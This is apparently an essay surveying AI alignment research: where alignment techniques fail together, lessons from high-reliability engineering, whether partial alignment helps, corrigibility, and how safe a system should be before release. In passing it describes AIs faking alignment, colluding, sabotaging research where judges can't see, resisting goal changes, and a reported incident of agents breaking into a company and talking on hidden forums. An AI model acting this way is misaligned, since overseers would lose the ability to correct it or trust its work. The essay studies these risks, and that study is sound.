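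They examine seven techniques, some in wide use and others mostly proposals:

- *human feedback*, in which people rate an AI's answers and training steers it towards those they prefer
- *AI feedback*, in which another AI does the rating, following written principles
- *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable AI, in the hope that the AI will do better than its supervisor
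- *debate*, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge
- *representation engineering*, in which researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them
- *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own
- *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, and the combined work is used to train a stronger AI

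Dung and Mai ask whether each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions. Their judgements come from reading the literature and reasoning about how each technique works, and they ran no experiments.

| Condition | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
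| AI starts pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
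| What the AI learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The first three techniques on the list are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. But they share five of the seven conditions, so a developer who uses all three has much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these conditions, but companies may not use them because they are too expensive or reduce performance too much. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which are under less pressure to compete, might use them.

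Debate and representation engineering are a more interesting pair because dangerous generalisation is the only condition the table lists as threatening both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they know of no highly capable general system trained by debate, and the two techniques may not be compatible.

Dung and Mai acknowledge that their results are tentative, and their paper is not fully consistent. They mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but say in the text that it may be prone to both. They also describe extreme capability as a threat to Scientist AI in the text, but put a question mark in the table. The techniques that look best in the table are therefore less secure than they appear.

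More fundamentally, the table contains no probabilities, so nobody can use it to calculate how often all seven techniques would fail at once. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions, and a shared weakness matters little if the condition is very unlikely. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they consider promising additions because they differ so much from the seven. Even so, the table is good evidence against multiplying the failure rates of human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation as if they were independent.

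### How engineers make things work the first time

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI safety could succeed by adopting the practices of other engineering fields, and that people worried about extinction are making a very dumb mistake by rejecting them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes doesn't call himself an expert on the subject, but he spent about six years as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. He describes their method roughly as follows:

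1. The engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about.
2. They know the conditions in which it has to work, including temperatures, vibrations, loads and any adversaries.
3. They understand the device well enough to predict its overall performance from the properties of its parts. Their models include the chance that parts will fail, which usually leads them to add redundancy, safety margins and regular inspections.
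4. They compare these models with detailed simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce a great deal of data, because a simple pass would not reveal what the models have left out.
5. They run realistic full-scale tests and check that the measurements match the predictions.
6. They build the device with scrupulous care, using checklists and inspecting it at each stage of assembly. They check software against its specification, and the specification against what the users need.
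7. They employ competent people who care about the result even when nobody is watching, in organisations that investigate faults and near-misses.

Byrnes thinks nobody can do this for AGI now, and the trouble starts at the first step. His colleagues could specify that a sensor should report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with noise below a certain level. He contrasts this with an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. An AGI doing such work would be valuable because it would do things its makers hadn't thought of, and it would do them too fast and on too large a scale for people to check.

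But Byrnes also thinks that AGI will need this kind of engineering. His colleagues tested their instrument for heat and radiation, but they couldn't rehearse a flight through the Sun's atmosphere. It had to work when it got there, and it did. He sees the first critical try with AGI the same way. He considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for making the task "very difficult" instead of "hopeless". He guesses that the specification would have to describe an AGI's motives or disposition, since nobody can list its actions in advance. He doesn't know how to write it, and he doubts that AI companies have the skill, the culture, the time or even the wish to do the rest.

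One objection is that developers only have to specify what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AGI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it obeyed only the letter, and that if it reliably obeyed the spirit, "don't do bad things" would be enough. But even conscientious people need to know the rules, because they can't always guess what others consider bad. Byrnes is right, though, that a longer list doesn't make the AGI any more willing to follow it.

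Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar process in eight steps and find that AI causes trouble in nearly all of them. Developers of a general-purpose model don't know where their customers will use it, so they can't define its environment or analyse the hazards there. They also don't understand in detail how the trained model works, so they can't check it against a specification. They can only test it from the outside, which gives very low confidence.

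Aviation's record suggests that the missing early steps are especially worrying. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from flawed requirements. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the software did what its specification required, but the designers had not accounted for a false reading from a single sensor.

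### Reliability and robustness

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a smaller goal. Even if nobody can engineer how an AGI behaves in the whole world, developers could try to make a single response from a language model 99.99% reliable against certain attacks. Similarly, car makers can make good brakes without solving every problem that cars cause.

Byrnes replied that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than ten kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but only 10% reliable, or completely unreliable, at high speed in cold rain. He is willing to believe that language models can become very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but he thinks they are much less robust, because they sometimes go badly wrong in strange situations and users have so far been able to talk every model into breaking its rules.

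Even extensive testing may not show how reliable a system will be once conditions change. About 30,000 trials without a failure would give a developer 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten thousand, but only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. A change in conditions can also make redundant safeguards fail together, because developers will probably have tested them all in the same safe setting.

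Byrnes doesn't think the speed of progress matters here, though some people expect gradual progress to solve the problem because each new AI would differ only slightly from the last. He compares gradual progress to preparing for a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere by first setting off one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large. If there is a threshold, small steps will cross it too. The analogy assumes that the smaller explosions give no useful warning. People who expect to learn from weaker AI systems reject that assumption, and Byrnes would agree that measurements can help if people understand the system well enough to extrapolate from the results.

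Another commenter, with a background in high-reliability computing, thought redundancy might help more than Byrnes allowed. The commenter argued that developers will be aligning a whole data centre of AIs rather than one AI chief executive, and that if 99.9% of them are aligned, the task becomes building a reliable institution from slightly unreliable members. Suppose five AIs vote on each important decision, and each has a 0.1% chance of voting for something catastrophic. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least three do so is about one in a hundred million. If the five are copies with the same flaw, the chance is still one in a thousand.

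The second case is a serious possibility. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that the agents were clones, instances of the same model. By his account they had also communicated on hidden forums, which would let one agent's misbehaviour spread to others. A voting system made of such agents would need members that differ from one another and can't coordinate.

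Other commenters wanted to apply strict engineering to the parts of the problem that people already understand. Engineers may not be able to predict what an AGI will do, but they know that it needs chips and electricity, and they could build a very reliable switch to cut the power to its data centre. The switch is worth having, but someone has to decide to use it in time, and an AI that hides its intentions gives them no reason to. One reader suggested starting from the outcomes that must never happen and designing the system to stay out of the states that make them possible. To protect a device from lightning, for instance, an engineer would make sure it is never outside in a thunderstorm. With this approach, people don't have to specify everything an AGI should do, but they still have to recognise the dangerous states.

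A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems was more worried about cost. In his experience, once a system is about 99.9% reliable, each further improvement costs far more than it gains. The builders have to leave out features, add new ones slowly and investigate even harmless oddities. He expected any AI company that worked this way to lose to competitors that didn't. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that critical systems require different methods, and that trying harder with ordinary ones isn't enough.

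## Whether partly successful alignment helps, fails or does harm

If the last steps towards near-perfect reliability take too much effort, developers will have to settle for partial alignment, which holds in most cases or covers most of what people value. How much that helps depends on how the outcome changes as alignment improves. The outcome could improve steadily, or it could stay catastrophic until alignment passes some threshold. It could also get worse before it gets better, if an AI that almost shares human values would do something more horrible than one that ignores them.

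The table illustrates each shape with invented numbers, where 0 is a future in which AI has killed everyone and 100 is the best future available.

| Degree of alignment | Slope | Cliff | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 90% | 90 | 0 | −200 |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Raising alignment from 50% to 90% does a lot of good on the slope, achieves nothing yet on the cliff, and makes things much worse in the dip unless someone goes on to complete the work.

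Even if survival requires alignment above a sharp threshold, research can improve the odds gradually, because nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 90% and 100%, each percentage point of alignment in that range adds ten percentage points to the chance of passing it. But on that assumption, running a system that is 95% aligned would still carry a 50% chance of killing everyone.

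"Degree of alignment" can also mean the share of the world's AIs that are aligned, how often one AI behaves well, or how closely its goals match human values. People who defend different shapes often have different meanings in mind, so some of their claims are compatible.

### Many AIs, most of them aligned

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, as long as it isn't the only superintelligence. The damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is poor and isolated.

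Barak treats intelligence as an amount of computing power that its owners can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Intelligence makes both attackers and defenders more effective, so he expects something like the present order to continue as long as defenders have far more of it. He also thinks very large attacks are disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extremely hard. He admits that the safe ratio of defence to attack could change, and that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed.

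On this view, every additional aligned AI improves the balance. Imperfect safeguards can also add up in the defenders' favour. If an AI company relies on its model to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker needs to get only one answer. If the company also monitors requests, the attacker has to escape notice every time. If a plot takes twenty requests and the monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, the attacker has about a 1% chance of going undetected.

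In a reply to critics of their paper *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a simple model in which the outcome also improves gradually as alignment becomes more reliable. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 60% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 60% chance of survival. If there are thousands, about 60% of them will be aligned. If the aligned and misaligned AIs then bargain instead of fighting, humanity could end up with about 60% of the available resources, which most people would prefer to a 60% chance of having everything.

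The paper also gives three reasons why the model might fail. The aligned and misaligned AIs might fight, the misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity whatever the aligned ones do, or alignment might make AIs less capable and so weaken their bargaining position. Shared failures are a further problem, because a 60% chance of each AI being aligned leads to about 60% of the population being aligned only if the AIs turn out aligned or misaligned independently.

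The slope also depends on defenders being able to stop any cheap weapon. If they couldn't stop one, a single misaligned AI in a hundred could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Barak expects aligned AIs to discover dangerous technologies first, which would leave time to prepare. He notes that governments quickly imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, but this is only modestly reassuring because the virus had already spread to many countries by then.

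Barak doesn't think any of this excuses unreliable systems. For high-stakes uses, he wants developers to be able to get as many "nines" of reliability as they need (99.9% is three nines) by spending more on safety, but he says nobody yet knows how to do this.

### An AI that helps to correct itself

Christiano's argument for a slope is about a single AI and its successors. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He thinks a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become better aligned over time.

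An agent that designs a successor will normally want it to share its goals, so if those goals are a distorted version of what people want, the distortion persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent wants its successor to share its overseer's preferences. It may understand those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want that understanding to improve. Each generation should then be closer to the overseer's preferences than the one before. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", and compares the AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble is harmless, rather than along a balance beam.

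The claim is plausible partly because an AI doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be lied to. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that such judgements only seem easy to humans. Christiano answers that recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan, so an AI clever enough to deceive people should be able to predict that they would object. But the prediction helps only if the AI acts on it. Christiano has in mind an AI that chooses its actions by how much its overseer would approve of them, which developers would still have to build.

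He accepts that the basin has edges. If an AI cooperates only because it shares people's long-term goals, a slight difference in those goals could turn it into an adversary. Some small changes to a mind would also push it out of the basin, and corrigibility learned in training may fail in unfamiliar conditions. A later post, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, discusses whether human values have a basin of their own. If they do, an AI that aims at those values directly would have some room for error.

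*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 machine-learning paper, states the same worry more precisely. Many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to prevent further changes to its goals, because after a change it would achieve less of what it currently wants. The paper proposes a way to remove that reason from nearly any goal. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block a correction at no cost, and that prediction determines its reward for accepting the correction, so it has nothing to gain by resisting. The method worked in two small simulated grid worlds, which is far from showing that it would work in a powerful general system.

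*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a LessWrong post, argues that correction will stop working before the most dangerous faults appear. It compares AI developers to engineers who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake, but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests will reveal leaks and poor handling, which the engineers can fix. Once the ship passes every test, they can make it safer only by working out how the ocean differs from the lake. With AI, the equivalent of the storm would come after an AI had helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims.

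People can discover an aim only when it comes within reach, and can drop a habit once they examine it. The post predicts that AIs will have similar hidden tendencies. A corrigible AI would gladly report any it noticed, but it could predict little better than its makers how it would think after becoming much more capable. The post also endorses Yudkowsky's concern that training away bad behaviour may only hide it.

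The post acknowledges that each fault people find and fix improves the odds, but predicts that the gains will run out quickly and concludes that this route to AGI is nearly certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining designs that would pass every test and then go wrong, and the post acknowledges that someone who searches for such flaws may overestimate the risk. The ship comparison shows that testing alone isn't enough, but not how many hidden faults an AI would have.

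### Why MIRI expects a cliff

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers who don't understand their AIs have little hope of getting through the first critical try, however long they experiment with weaker AIs beforehand, so they can't count on step-by-step improvement to let them get by with imperfect alignment. It accepts that a tolerance for error is possible in principle, but argues that building it in would take designers who knew what they were doing. It describes the field as still in its "alchemy phase", in which developers grow AIs through training and can't read the result.

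The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. The supplement suggests, as a guess, that machine intelligence has thresholds, but says the argument works without them. The AI that causes the book's fictional catastrophe is not far beyond human level.

One way a powerful AI could be 95% aligned and still leave people with nothing is by pursuing a goal that is nearly right in form but badly wrong in substance. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that is meant to serve human preferences but whose actual goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, and people could correct it about the colour as often as they liked, but it would still fill the universe with paperclips.

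The other 5% may also not be accidental. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how developers might argue that an AI doing safety research is safe even though it sometimes gives wrong answers. The main danger it considers is that the AI deliberately makes its errors where human judges can't catch them, so that together they sabotage the research. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and ten are wrong. If only ten answers matter and the errors are random, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are right. A scheming AI with the same error rate could get all ten wrong.

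So a small shortfall in alignment is likely to be disastrous if an AI pursues the wrong part of its goals hard enough to crowd out the rest, or if it misbehaves where misbehaviour does the most damage. Disaster is less likely if errors are random and people can recover from each one. An AI that cared about people only a little might also spare them, since leaving them the Earth would mean giving up only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. MIRI doesn't expect such slight concern to save humanity, and some writers think it could lead to something worse than extinction.

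### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, discusses such outcomes on his website Reducing Suffering. He uses "near miss" to mean an attempt at alignment that almost succeeded, whereas in ordinary safety work the term means an accident that almost happened. An AI that had learned most of what people value might create enormous numbers of minds like ours and get something wrong, while an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no particular reason to create such minds.

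In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI with a perfect description of human values is meant to maximise them, but a fault reverses the sign and it minimises them. A more accurate description makes the result worse. Tomasik calls this a toy example and says that sanity checks, error-correcting memory and independent teams could guard against it. But people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told colleagues that an email from hackers was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", and his mistake did more harm than gibberish would have.

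In his other example, which involves no reversal, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and the creatures suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be far less than if the AI were trying to cause it, but still astronomical in scale.

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most revenue somewhere in between. There would be no near misses without alignment research, because AI would not come close to human values, and none with perfect research. The risk peaks between these extremes. More research increases it before the peak and reduces it afterwards, and nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on.

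Whether the dip should discourage someone from alignment research depends on how much worse than extinction they think the worst outcome is. Suppose the best future counts as 1 and extinction as 0, and alignment research brings a 20% chance of the best future and a 0.1% chance of the worst. If the worst future counts as −1, the research is clearly worthwhile. If it counts as −1,000, the expected value is 0.2 − 1, or −0.8, and anyone who accepts those figures should want protection against near misses before the rest of the work goes ahead.

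Tomasik's own calculation is more extreme. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is possible. An AI that tried to reduce suffering could remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the goal reversed, so that it tried to increase suffering, would add nearly all the rest. Giving an AI a concern about suffering would then do harm on average if the chance of a reversal were more than one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that giving an AI this concern is harmful overall.

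He is also unsure whether near misses cause more suffering than other outcomes. A nearly aligned AI might at least avoid causing the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximiser might simulate suffering minds whenever that was useful. A nearly aligned AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create fewer conscious beings than an aligned one would. The dip is therefore a real possibility, but there is little evidence for it. It requires an AI that nobody can correct and that learns enough about human values to create beings that can suffer, but not enough to treat them well.

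People worried about such futures don't usually conclude that alignment research should stop. Tomasik thinks research on avoiding near misses would achieve more than changing the total amount of alignment work. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding some of the worst outcomes is easier than hitting one very specific target. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), consider these risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability, but add that superintelligence could also help prevent them.

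### The doomed rock climber

Alignment that falls slightly short is dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures can be harmful even when they work as intended. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. She may break a few bones if she falls now, but a later fall from higher up may kill her, so giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

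The argument about AI has four premises:

1. *Certain failure:* a safety failure will occur. The paper suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse:* the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison:* the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
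4. *Common decency:* people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and invite anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to all safety measures, since some, such as sterilising surgical instruments, don't make the thing they're applied to more dangerous later.

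They consider three kinds of reply. *Optimism* is the view that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure isn't certain. *Mitigation* means accepting that AI will fail but trying to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. *Holism* is the view that the first failure is the wrong thing to look at, because people may learn from it, because AI may do enough good beforehand to make up for it, or because a catastrophe is coming anyway and people might as well prevent smaller ones on the way. They treat holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but it fits better as a challenge to the getting-worse premise, since a holist can agree that safety measures make the first failure bigger and still deny that they make the world worse.

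The answers to all three replies use the same three ideas. *Bottlenecking* means that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a device for cutting the power, which limits how reliable it can be. The *perfection barrier* is the growing difficulty of each further improvement. Hitting the inner tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, while doing damage takes no precision. *Equilibrium fluctuation* is the danger that remains if AI improves safety as fast as it increases the capacity for harm. Random changes will sometimes put the capacity for harm ahead of safety, and the later this happens, the more damage it does. The paper compares this to Superman and Lex Luthor both getting stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, one lapse is enough for a disaster.

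A footnote in the paper questions the view that even a very small chance of success makes safety work worthwhile, because a small bullseye is hard to hit and may be surrounded by hazards. This argument depends on a dip rather than a cliff, since with a cliff, missing would leave people no worse off than if they hadn't tried.

### Failure that is likely but not certain

The argument allows for uncertainty about how much damage a failure would do, but it assumes that a failure will happen. If failure is avoidable, a safeguard makes it less likely, but also makes any failure that still happens worse. Suppose AI without a safeguard has an 80% chance of a failure that kills a million people. With a safeguard, AI becomes more powerful before any failure, and a failure kills three million.

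| | Chance of failure | Deaths if it fails | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80% | 1 million | 800,000 |
| Strong safeguard | 20% | 3 million | 600,000 |
| Weak safeguard | 60% | 3 million | 1,800,000 |

The strong safeguard helps, but the weak one does harm. If a failure becomes three times as deadly, the safeguard has to cut its probability to less than a third of its original value, which here means below about 27%. When failure is almost certain, a safeguard can make up for much less extra damage. Cutting the probability from 99% to 90% offsets only a 10% increase in damage.

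Certainty that alignment will fail is more plausible than it first appears, because the threshold for failure is low. If people use powerful AI for decades, an accident that kills 10,000 people may be very likely. But that is no reason to be certain of Armageddon. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that *AI Survival Stories* doesn't show that very powerful AIs would come into destructive conflict with humanity at all. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't claim that alignment has an extremely low chance of success, even over thousands of years.

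The three obstacles don't make failure certain either. Suppose the damage from a failure starts at a million deaths and doubles every year, while the chance of a failure starts at 10% a year and falls by two-thirds each year. The chance that no failure ever happens is then about 86%, and total expected deaths are less than 300,000. Optimism is therefore coherent, but it requires very fast progress. According to Barak, air travel took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about a hundred, or roughly 9% a year. That rate would be far too slow if damage doubled every year.

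Fluctuations in the balance between safety and danger make disaster certain only if neither side has a lasting advantage. Suppose safety starts ten steps ahead of danger, and its lead grows or shrinks by one step each year. If both are equally likely, danger will eventually catch up. If the lead has a 60% chance of growing each year, the chance that danger ever catches up is less than 2%.

### If damage has a maximum, or small failures teach nothing

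A fall from a thousand feet is no worse for a climber than one from five hundred, since either would be fatal. The paper acknowledges this but says the harm from AI may have no such maximum, because an AI that could kill everyone might torture them instead. If there is a maximum, according to the paper, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal.

Above that level, the argument reverses. If an AI failure would kill all eight billion people whenever it happened, delaying it from ten years to thirty would give them 160 billion more years of life in total without making the failure any worse. The argument is strongest against safeguards that delay a survivable failure until AI is powerful enough to cause one that people wouldn't survive.

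It also assumes that an early fall ends the climb, or at least changes how it continues, as when a climber with broken bones goes home. If AI companies carried on after a small disaster as if nothing had happened, removing safeguards would add the small disaster to the large one. The paper considers a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. People should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack would then be the larger one on the town, because total deaths would fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

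Cappelen and colleagues reply that the future of AI is less certain than this, and that losing the village might prompt precautions that save the town. With these figures, losing the village would have to increase the chance of saving the town by more than one in fifteen to be worth it. So their argument depends on people responding well to early failures. Yet they tell holists who hope to learn from failure that human institutions may apply the lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. That doubt also weakens their case for letting AI fail early.

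*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, suggests that early failures might help, because accidents could persuade the public to support a ban on dangerous AI research. Preventing those accidents could therefore make a ban less likely. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred find this idea intuitively appealing but doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. If an AI killed a small number of people, companies that profit from AI could call it a technical glitch and promise to fix it. An accident too serious to dismiss this way might come too late. There might also be no warning, because a deceptive AI could behave well until it was strong enough to defeat humanity.

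They suggest using public anger about job losses from rapid automation instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, though New Jersey still bans self-service petrol. Bans after accidents may have a better record, but the argument from the climber needs evidence that they do and that such bans last.

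### Safeguards that limit power

The comparison premise is true of many safeguards. If AI keeps getting more powerful and a safeguard delays the first failure, AI will be more powerful when it fails. Safety work may also attract funding or make AI easier to sell, which would speed up its development.

The premise is false for measures that stop AI from becoming more powerful. When the abstract of Cappelen and colleagues' paper appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that they had overlooked the main measure Yudkowsky and others call for, halting development. That would be like getting the climber to come down. Another reader asked whether the paper simply assumed its conclusion. A more sympathetic reader thought the argument applied to his own alignment proposals, but added that companies seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising alignment method. If so, withholding safeguards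 won't stop AI from becoming more powerful.

A halt is hard to arrange for the same reason. Dung and Mai point out that never building anything more capable than the AI of 2010 isn't a workable safety plan, because more powerful systems are so useful that many developers would build them anyway.

Measures that reduce damage are harder to classify. Cappelen and colleagues warn that such measures can make the time of failure less predictable without changing its average. Suppose damage grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average time is still year 10, but the average damage rises to 125 units. But Cappelen and colleagues also consider fixing handles to the rock face, which would help the climber get higher and give her something to grab as she fell. They accept that the handles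 could be a great idea, because she might fall from higher up and still be hurt less. For AI, the equivalent might be a system that can do more useful work but has no access to anything it could use to cause a disaster.

The remaining premise is common decency, and the paper says that rejecting it to escape the argument would be "a bit desperate". The premise is hard to reject if the calculation includes everything that matters, such as the diseases AI might cure before it fails. But there may be moral limits on how people pursue the better result. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone may greatly increase the risk of serious accidents for a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they don't support causing or allowing accidents, and only want people to be ready to act when one happens. Someone who follows the climbing argument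 can't give that answer, because the argument requires withholding a safeguard that would have prevented the accident.

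## How safe an AI system should be before it is released

A 1% chance of success can justify alignment research, but a 1% chance of catastrophe is much harder to justify when releasing an AI would be the cause. The developer can also usually wait, and in a year people may know how to make the system safer. (The same reasoning applies to training a dangerous system or using it inside a company, which can also cause a catastrophe.)

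Whether 1% is too much depends on what waiting would achieve and what it would cost. Releasing now is better than releasing later only if

(*p*<sub>now</sub> − *p*<sub>later</sub>) × *V* < *C*

Here *p*<sub>now</sub> is the probability of catastrophe if the developer releases now, and *p*<sub>later</sub> is the probability if it waits, including any catastrophe during the wait. *V* is the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy, and *C* is the value lost by delaying.

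A 1% risk of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If a year of safety work would halve that risk, delaying release for that year would save 40 million expected lives. If the delay has no downside, even a cut from 1% to 0.99% justifies waiting a year, because it saves 800,000 expected lives.

But people may die during a delay whom the AI would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). If the AI would have prevented all those deaths, waiting a year to save 40 million expected lives would lose more lives than it saved, and the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by more than about 0.78 percentage points. If the AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the delay would lose 6.2 million lives, and the developer should wait.

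The choice also depends on how much longer people would live. Suppose the AI would give each of those 62 million people ten more years, while a catastrophe would take forty years from the average person's life. Waiting would then lose 620 million years of life but save 1.6 billion, so it is better after all.

Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, with people living to about 80, roughly a trillion people are still to be born. Halving a 1% risk of extinction then saves about five billion expected lives. Even if the AI would have prevented every death during a year's delay, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 16,000. This calculation treats the loss of a future person as just as bad as the death of a living one, which many people reject.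 It also assumes that the delay doesn't add a similar risk, for example from a war or an engineered pandemic.

Competitors can make waiting risky. Suppose waiting would halve a company's own risk from 1% to 0.5%, but there is a 20% chance that a less careful rival releases first, with a 5% risk. The total risk if the company waits is about 1.4%, so releasing now, at 1%, is safer. Every company can reason this way, even if all of them would prefer that everyone waited. According to AiNews, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A government that could make every company wait would not face this problem, at least within its own borders.

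### Proposed limits

Safety engineers try to show that a system is safe enough by making a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines as a structured, defensible argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Neither definition specifies how much risk is acceptable.

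Bloomfield and Rushby consider the required level of safety a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People seem to accept deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, and one judgement they cite is that people tolerate deaths caused by self-driving cars 100 times less than deaths caused by human drivers. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks to tolerate. No comparable process has set a limit for advanced AI.

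*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping existential risk, for example at 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. This cap is strict compared with the risks the group expects without regulation, but very loose compared with the limits in aviation and nuclear power. If three companies each stayed at the cap for a year, their combined risk would be about 30%.

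The Effective Altruism Forum poll on the meaning of doom also asked for the lowest p(doom) at which developing AGI would be unacceptable, and the median answer was again 1%. This is very weak evidence of what people would accept, since only about five to seven people answered, all self-selected forum users. One participant put the limit at 80%, but was thinking mostly of futures in which AI takes control without oppressing people. This participant also wanted developers to pause at AGI to reduce the risk.

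A safety limit is of little use if nobody can meet it in the time available. Gan, an economist, models a laboratory that has to keep its monthly risk below about 1% while reaching each stage of development no more than a year late, because a rival might overtake it. In the scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without further safety research, so the laboratory has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17 months if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety research, out of a maximum of 30 for the whole project. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadlines.

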